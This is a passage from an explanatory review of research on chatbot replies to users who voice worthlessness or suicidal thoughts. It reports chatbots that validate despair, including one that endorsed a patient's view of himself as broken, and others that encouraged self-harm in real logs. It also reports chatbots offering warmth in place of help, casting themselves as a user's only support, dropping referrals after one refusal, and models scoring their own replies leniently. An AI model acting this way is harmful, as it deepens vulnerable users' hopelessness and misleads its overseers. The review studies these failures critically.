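The selection of conversations for these tests also shows how common bad replies were. In 518 of the 720 conversations with the eight other chatbots, at least one reply scored 7 or more before the conversation ended. This happened in two of the 90 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself scored the individual replies, and the researchers found that models score their own conversations almost a point more leniently than other judges do.

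Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the risk, since 30 invented users can't represent everyone who might need help. But the figure of 518 is not a lower bound for ordinary conversations, because the simulated users were trying to produce a failure, while a real person who feels worthless may accept the first kind thing a chatbot tells her. The tests also left out the extra instructions, safety filters and memory of the consumer products.

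### Co-rumination with a chatbot

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, looked for harm that builds up over a course of therapy. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro play 15 patients with alcohol problems. Each patient had internal ratings from 1 to 5 for states such as hopelessness and for how strongly they held beliefs like "I am worthless", and Gemini 2.5 Pro updated these ratings after every reply. The patients had up to four weekly sessions with ChatGPT, with Gemini, or with a "Psychologist" on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. For comparison, some patients read an official booklet about drinking, and others talked to a deliberately cruel chatbot.

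The researchers counted how often a patient lost touch with reality or with their sense of self during a session. This happened 13 times with the Character.AI psychologist, 12 times with ChatGPT instructed to act as a therapist, seven times with ChatGPT without those instructions, four times with the booklet and twice with Gemini, which had the same therapist instructions. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that the main cause was co-rumination.

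In one Character.AI session, a patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine. The chatbot suggested feeling along the walls for a way out. Each time the patient gave a new reason this wouldn't work, the chatbot offered another tip about the mine, until the patient said there was no "me" left to feel the walls. The chatbot kept to the metaphor and never asked about the patient's life.

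In another simulated session, a patient whose father had been cruel described themselves as a bad tool that belonged in the bin. The chatbot called a similar comparison a good analogy and explained at length that the father saw the patient as broken and not worth fixing. Most of its sentences were about the father's opinion, so one could argue that it was describing the belief without agreeing with it. But it never suggested that the father was wrong, and it finished by predicting that the patient would break again. The patient died by suicide after the session. A therapist who says "You feel you're a failure" and stops there makes a milder version of the same mistake.

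Steenstra and colleagues showed some of the sessions to nine people who worked or were training in psychology, medicine or nursing. One complained of "a lot of reflecting when there could have been some redirecting". Another pointed to the simulated thoughts of a patient who found a reply validating but also felt it confirmed their hopelessness. A language model wrote those thoughts, so they don't show how a person would have taken the reply, but they illustrate the risk Linehan's critics had in mind.

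Clinicians who later reviewed the results noticed that the simulated patients rated the Character.AI psychologist highly, although many of the patients did badly. One clinician said that her own clients early in her career had also liked her but hardly improved.

Instructing models to act as therapists didn't reliably help. The instructions asked for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that relies heavily on reflecting back what the client says. ChatGPT's patients had 362 bad outcomes, such as relapses or lost friendships, with these instructions and 217 without them. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a role weakened the model's ordinary safeguards.

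Patients given the booklet had 489 bad outcomes, though, more than the patients of any of these chatbots, and a booklet can't co-ruminate. Many of the bad outcomes must therefore come from how the simulation treats a patient who gets little help. The totals also depend on how many weeks patients stayed in treatment, since no more bad outcomes could occur after a patient dropped out.

The simulated patients were least reliable on negative beliefs about oneself, the trait that matters most for Swann's theory. The researchers checked whether each patient's answers to standard questionnaires matched its assigned traits. The match was weaker for these beliefs (.61) than for any of the other nine states, though it was very close for hopelessness (.97). The simulated patients may also have stayed in conversations that real patients would leave. One reviewer thought a session had degenerated because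 "two AI just got stuck in a loop with one another", and a real patient might have closed the app when given advice about the walls of an imaginary mine.

### Replies to real users

Chatbots also ruminate less dramatically with real people, if at all. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation. Some came from donated chats with Character.AI or Replika, a companion app. The rest came from 110 people who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week in a four-week study. A language model sorted each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed, and each reply by what it mainly did.

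Self-criticism and hopelessness mostly fall under what the researchers call internal distress, which has no outside trigger and includes guilt. GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to answer this kind of distress with advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no usual response, probably because the chats involved 112 different characters, but it was more likely than GPT-4.1 to only affirm the feeling.

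GPT-4.1 agreed with users several times more often when they stated a belief than when they sent any other kind of message, though even then it asked a question more often than it agreed. We can learn little about Nadia from this, because the belief category was for views about the world, such as that people have become selfish. Under the labelling instructions, a reply agreeing with her that she was useless would probably have counted as emotional validation, which is defined broadly enough to include agreeing with a user's reasoning. So these labels can't separate acknowledging a feeling from confirming a self-view.

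GPT-4.1's chance of answering internal distress with a question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. For distress with an outside cause, such as an argument or a lost job, it fell by about 6.5 points a week. These declines matter because a question, like Ruth's about the manager, is often the first step in examining a belief.

Replies that set a limit, disagreed or referred the user to outside help became more common when users were in internal distress. Disagreement accounted for only 8% of GPT-4.1's overall increase in such replies, and most of the rest came from limits and referrals. These shares are rough because the first week had only 21 such replies.

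Chu and colleagues checked whether users had started to write about different things and found no sign that they had. A simpler count of replies confirmed the decline for distress with an outside cause. The count also fell for internal distress, but by too little to rule out chance. The decline may have a harmless explanation, because the chatbot remembered earlier sessions and an assistant that already knows a user's situation has less to ask. If so, the decline should be smaller when users bring up a new problem, but Chu and colleagues didn't test this.

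This is the only one of these audits in which the users described as depressed were real people. The researchers split GPT-4.1's users into two groups, which averaged about 15 and 4 on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. GPT-4.1 asked the more depressed group fewer questions when something external had upset them. Replika, by contrast, asked its more depressed users more questions about internal distress and agreed with their beliefs less. The groups were small, and Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Together, the results don't support the idea that assistants in general learn to confirm what depressed users think of themselves.

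### Warm replies that leave the belief alone

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) scored 28 chatbots on ten abilities in Chinese and English. One is "calibrated challenge", which means validating the person first and then questioning what they think, using their own words and phrasing the challenge as an invitation. Another is helping people regulate emotion, which includes helping them see an event differently. Both were common weaknesses. The most frequent failure was offering warmth in place of real support, and chatbots built for role-play ranked near the bottom.

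In one example, a woman tells a chatbot she is terrified of getting married. In one version, the chatbot begins its reply with "Oh sweetheart, that's such a normal thing to feel" and assures her that she and her fiancé will be very happy. She answers "mm" and says nothing more. In another version, the chatbot suggests that marriage looks to her like giving up her own say, and she explains that she is afraid of losing control of her life.

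The woman is a simulated user, and she goes quiet because Liu and colleagues built her to withdraw when someone dismisses her fear. They trained the simulator partly on real users' messages, so her reaction is plausible, but the benchmark can't prove that people dislike this kind of reassurance because that assumption is built into it. Its scores for calibrated challenge depend less on the assumption, since the judges rated what the chatbots wrote.

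The second reply is also risky, because it expresses the woman's fear so well that it may make her more convinced that marriage means losing control.

*Safer for Whom?*, an eating-disorder audit from November 2026, is the only one of these studies whose scoring distinguishes between confirming a belief, offering empty reassurance, and acknowledging the feeling without confirming the belief. The researchers put 97 real questions from an online forum to three freely downloadable models, Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, and scored the answers on seven risks. The models were best at refusing to help users hide their symptoms, and worst at withholding general diet advice and encouragement of disordered eating. Their performance at avoiding reinforcing negative self-beliefs fell in between.

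The researchers also added invented user profiles to the same questions. High-risk replies were about twice as common without a profile as with one, and profiles that openly mentioned an eating disorder raised the safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. These models were more careful when told about an illness, which runs against the worry that an assistant will agree more with vulnerable users when it has information about their vulnerability.

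But the extra care depended on whether the user fit a stereotype. Replies to profiles with a low body weight scored 15 to 25 points safer than replies to identical questions from profiles with a high body weight. An assistant might similarly be gentle with a user who sounds depressed but miss the same negative self-view in someone who jokes about being useless.

A clinician who checked a sample agreed with the automated scores more closely on negative self-beliefs than on any other risk. But the clinician saw the replies without the questions, and it is hard to tell whether a reply confirms a belief without knowing what the user believed. Across all seven risks, when the two disagreed, the automated judge was more often the more lenient. The audit also covered only first replies and asked for no more than 150 words, which leaves little room to acknowledge a feeling and then question the belief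 behind it.

### How often chatbots do each

None of these studies measured how often chatbots confirm low self-worth, offer empty reassurance or question the belief when real people criticise themselves. The labels from Chu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often chatbots question the belief. Across the three platforms, 18% of replies asked a follow-up question, 15% gave advice, 11% only affirmed the user's feelings and 6% offered care or company. Only 2% set a limit, disagreed or referred the user elsewhere. Nearly half were small talk, role-play or help with tasks, since two-thirds of users' messages showed no vulnerability.

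That 2% includes the replies in which a chatbot disputes what a user thinks. The researchers sorted it into narrower categories, and the last column shows each category's share of all replies, calculated from their figures.

| | Replies (approx.) | Limits, disagreement or referral | Of which disagreement | Disagreement as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7,200 | 136 | 17% | 0.3% |
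| Character.AI | 3,150 | 221 | 64% | 4.5% |
| Replika | 13,250 | 157 | 54% | 0.6% |

The labelling model caught only about a third of the replies that human readers put in this category, so the true shares may be about three times as high. Even then, GPT-4.1 would have disputed what a user thought in only about one reply in a hundred. Some of its questions may have challenged users' thinking more gently, as a therapist's do, but the labels don't show which ones. Character.AI's figure may be higher partly because some creators wrote their characters to be argumentative.

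How often chatbots confirm a user's negative self-view is harder to estimate. Open agreement with a belief made up 2% of replies, but that excludes agreement with self-criticism, which would be counted in the 11% that affirmed feelings. Empty reassurance could fall under either affirmation or care. The simulations show that some chatbots will go along with a user's despair if the user presses hard enough, but not how often real users do so.

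Existing data would allow a proper count of how often chatbots agree with users' self-criticism. Chu and colleagues have 1,282 messages from real users in internal distress, along with the replies. Researchers could select the messages in which users criticise themselves and grade the replies by the three levels in *Safer for Whom?*, with clinicians reading both. The data also include depression scores for GPT-4.1's users, so the same count could show whether the chatbot agreed more often with people who had a lower opinion of themselves.

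## How language models answer suicidal users

Some of the people who tell a chatbot that they are worthless are also thinking of killing themselves. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still held in February 2026, when OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it amounted to about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figure substantially. Anthropic has published a figure for a much wider category, reporting that 2.9% of conversations with its Claude models are for emotional support, advice or companionship (cited in Moore, Anthis and colleagues, *Characterizing Delusional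 Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic also test how their models reply to suicidal users. OpenAI ran its October 2025 version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and an automated grader found that 91% of the replies followed the company's guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had picked conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the 9% of replies that broke the guidelines is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Anthropic reported appropriate replies to 98.6% to 99.3% of single messages for its Claude 4.5 models. But a test of single replies can't show what happens after a user turns down a chatbot's suggestion to call a helpline.

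### After the user declines help

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested this in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each chatbot. The simulated user first disclosed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act on them. When the chatbot recommended help from any person or service outside the conversation, the user declined, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times. Then the user changed the subject to medieval history.

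The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed in how long they continued after users refused. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

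The table shows five of them. The first and last columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the middle two are shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

| | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Asked about the user's safety | Asked what stood in the way of getting help | Mentioned outside help again after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
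| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help to the end but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending help almost at once, but it always asked about safety, and in three-quarters of its conversations it came back to outside help later. The script changed the subject as soon as a reply left out the recommendation, so a chatbot that asked a question first and came back to outside help two replies later would score zero. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the chatbot had given up on recommending help.

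Nepal and colleagues tested two successive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version always stopped making crisis referrals sooner. The drop was large only for OpenAI's two chatbots, where the average fell by about half. The researchers can't say why. Approval training could explain it, since a user who says he would rather keep talking will probably like a reply that lets him. Developers may also have cut back on crisis referrals on purpose, because some researchers argue that chatbots make them when they aren't appropriate.

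The chatbots did respond to how serious the disclosure was. They refused an average of 4.27 times when the user expressed an intention to act, against 3.01 when the user only wished to be dead. After the change of subject, they brought up outside help again in 68% of the first group and 40% of the second.

The researchers used the models directly, without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested the Claude app in March and found that it offered crisis resources, including a way to call or text the American 988 line. It kept offering them when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. The app's features may explain the difference, but Nepal and colleagues also tested later models.

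### Neither repeating the advice nor dropping it

A suicidal user is likely to refuse the first suggestion to seek help. Nepal and colleagues point out that only a minority of people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide call it, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. A chatbot that drops the subject after one refusal therefore gives up when persuasion is needed, but repeating the same advice ten times only offers the user what he has already turned down.

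The researchers take gatekeeper training as their example of a better approach. It teaches people without clinical training to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them with it. Much of the persuading is finding out what keeps the person from accepting help. Of the 8,818 replies in the study that urged outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way.

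Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has thought of ending his life and doesn't want to talk to anyone else. Mentioning the helpline a fourth time won't change his mind. If the chatbot asks what makes it hard to tell his family, he may say that his sister has just had a baby and has enough to worry about. The chatbot can then ask whether she would want to know and offer to help him write her a two-line message, while making sure he is safe for now and knows how to reach urgent help. He may still refuse. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested which way of continuing the conversation makes people more likely to get help.

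### "The only one I can talk to"

The second scripted refusal included the words "you're the only one I can actually talk to". This is a belief about other people, and often about oneself as well, since a person may think nobody would listen because she is a burden or not worth the trouble. If a chatbot answers warmly but never mentions anyone else again, it implicitly confirms her belief by acting as if it were true, even though it hasn't agreed that she is a burden.

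Nepal and colleagues found signs of this. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −.80 across the 17 chatbots). This finding is less certain than the correlation suggests, because three other language models that recoded a sample of the replies found chatbots presenting themselves this way less often, and one ranked the chatbots rather differently.

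The study also provides less evidence about yielding to the belief than about yielding to a preference. The user said "you're the only one" only to chatbots that had kept recommending help after the first refusal, so Claude Opus 5.5 received those words in at most two of its 150 conversations. The researchers tried to record whether replies accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot, but they dropped the measure because the model coding the replies and the person checking it agreed too little.

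OpenAI has trained against this kind of yielding. In its published example, a user says he prefers talking to AI, and the model replies that it can add to what people give him but not replace them, then asks what makes talking to it easier. The company's automated grader found that 97% of the October 2025 model's replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance met its guidelines, up from 50%. Yet when Nepal and colleagues tested five OpenAI models a year later, each asked about barriers in at most 2.4% of its replies after a refusal. A model may therefore ask a lonely user what he finds hard about people but not ask a suicidal user the same question.

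### Why people with suicidal thoughts turn to AI

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. About half (51.5%) had wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves in the past year. Participants were asked why they turned to AI instead of a person and could choose more than one reason.

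| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Fear of judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Having nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Professional help was too expensive | 30.7% |
| Professional help was not available soon enough | 29.2% |
| Thinking the problem was not serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
| Fear of what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

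The researchers offered more reasons about other people than about access to care, which may have made participants more likely to choose reasons about other people. Still, 71.3% of the participants were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so most of them weren't using AI as a substitute for care they couldn't get.

The leading reason matters because, in the interpersonal theory of suicide (which is separate from Coyne's theory of depression), believing you are a burden is a cause of the wish to die. A woman who takes her distress to a chatbot to spare her friends never finds out whether they would have minded. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them. Those experiments were not about suicidal crises, and one survey question about burdening others doesn't measure the belief the theory describes.

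People also refuse help for reasons unrelated to a low opinion of themselves. One participant feared that going into hospital would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's. A chatbot can't tell this kind of refusal from one based on feeling worthless unless it asks.

The survey also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. The most popular reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. The researchers scored how far each participant favoured crisis resources or a handover to a human over replies that continued the conversation. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year scored +1.30, those with such thoughts +0.54, and those with at least two signs of risk +0.07, where zero means no preference. This pattern resembles many of the experiments on praise, in which people with negative self-views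 preferred praise less strongly than others did but didn't prefer criticism. The survey doesn't show what participants would want in an actual crisis.

Participants rated the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot's replies. They rated honesty about uncertainty and limits highest and emotional warmth lowest, with respectful disagreement in between.

Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits from AI as other participants, but more reliance on it and more harmful experiences. About 16% of all participants said that AI was their only support, and 70% of those had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey can't show whether AI had replaced other support or whether these people had lacked support before using it. It also can't show that referrals work. Participants whose chatbots suggested professional help were no more likely to report contacting a professional.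 Those whose chatbots suggested a friend or relative were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, but this may be because people who already had close friends received that suggestion more often.

### Agreeing that there is no hope

A chatbot can leave "you're the only one" unchallenged and still insist that things may get better. Agreeing that life isn't worth living, or supporting an intention to end it, is a different and more serious failure. Some of the evidence comes from simulations such as the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, in which simulated users who felt hopeless pressed chatbots to agree with them. Moore and colleagues studied real conversations, collecting chat logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with chatbots. Most of them had developed delusions while using chatbots, and one died by suicide.

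Among 391,562 messages, the researchers confirmed 69 in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in about 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10%, or roughly seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Acknowledging pain is not concerning by itself, since the chatbot can do so without agreeing that the pain will never end. The rate of encouraging or facilitating self-harm is alarming, but we can't infer from it how often this happens to other users, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm. Most of the conversations were also with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default model.

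A chatbot can also miss signs that a user is suicidal. In an earlier test, published in 2025, Moore and other colleagues gave models messages that only hinted at suicidal intent, and some models answered the literal question without addressing the hint.

Neither the logs nor the survey measures agreement with hopelessness specifically. Moore and colleagues counted replies that encouraged or facilitated self-harm, but a reply can agree that nothing will improve without doing either. In the survey, 54% of participants said a chatbot had normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 67% among those with active suicidal thoughts and 44% among the rest. Each figure combines the two failures and relies on people's memories of a whole year.

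### Lawsuits

Several families blame chatbots for a relative's death. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, sued the company in Florida in 2024. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. Moore and colleagues report that two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide.

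In February 2026 OpenAI announced that a court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. It asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant facts. In June a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an American court, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

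These complaints contain allegations, not findings. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and note that such cases can't show how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Someone may have confided in a chatbot because they were already suicidal. Chat logs can show whether a chatbot agreed with someone's despair, but not what that person would have done if it had answered differently.

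Character.AI has meanwhile announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later added a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT can alert. An alert could reach that contact even after the user has turned down a referral, but a person who believes she has nobody or would only be a burden is unlikely to have named anyone.

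### What California requires

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Referral is already the part of these conversations that chatbots handle most consistently. All 17 in the study by Nepal and colleagues recommended outside help. The researchers say current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses. A chatbot could therefore give a crisis line's number once, agree that it is the only one the user can talk to, and still have made the referral.
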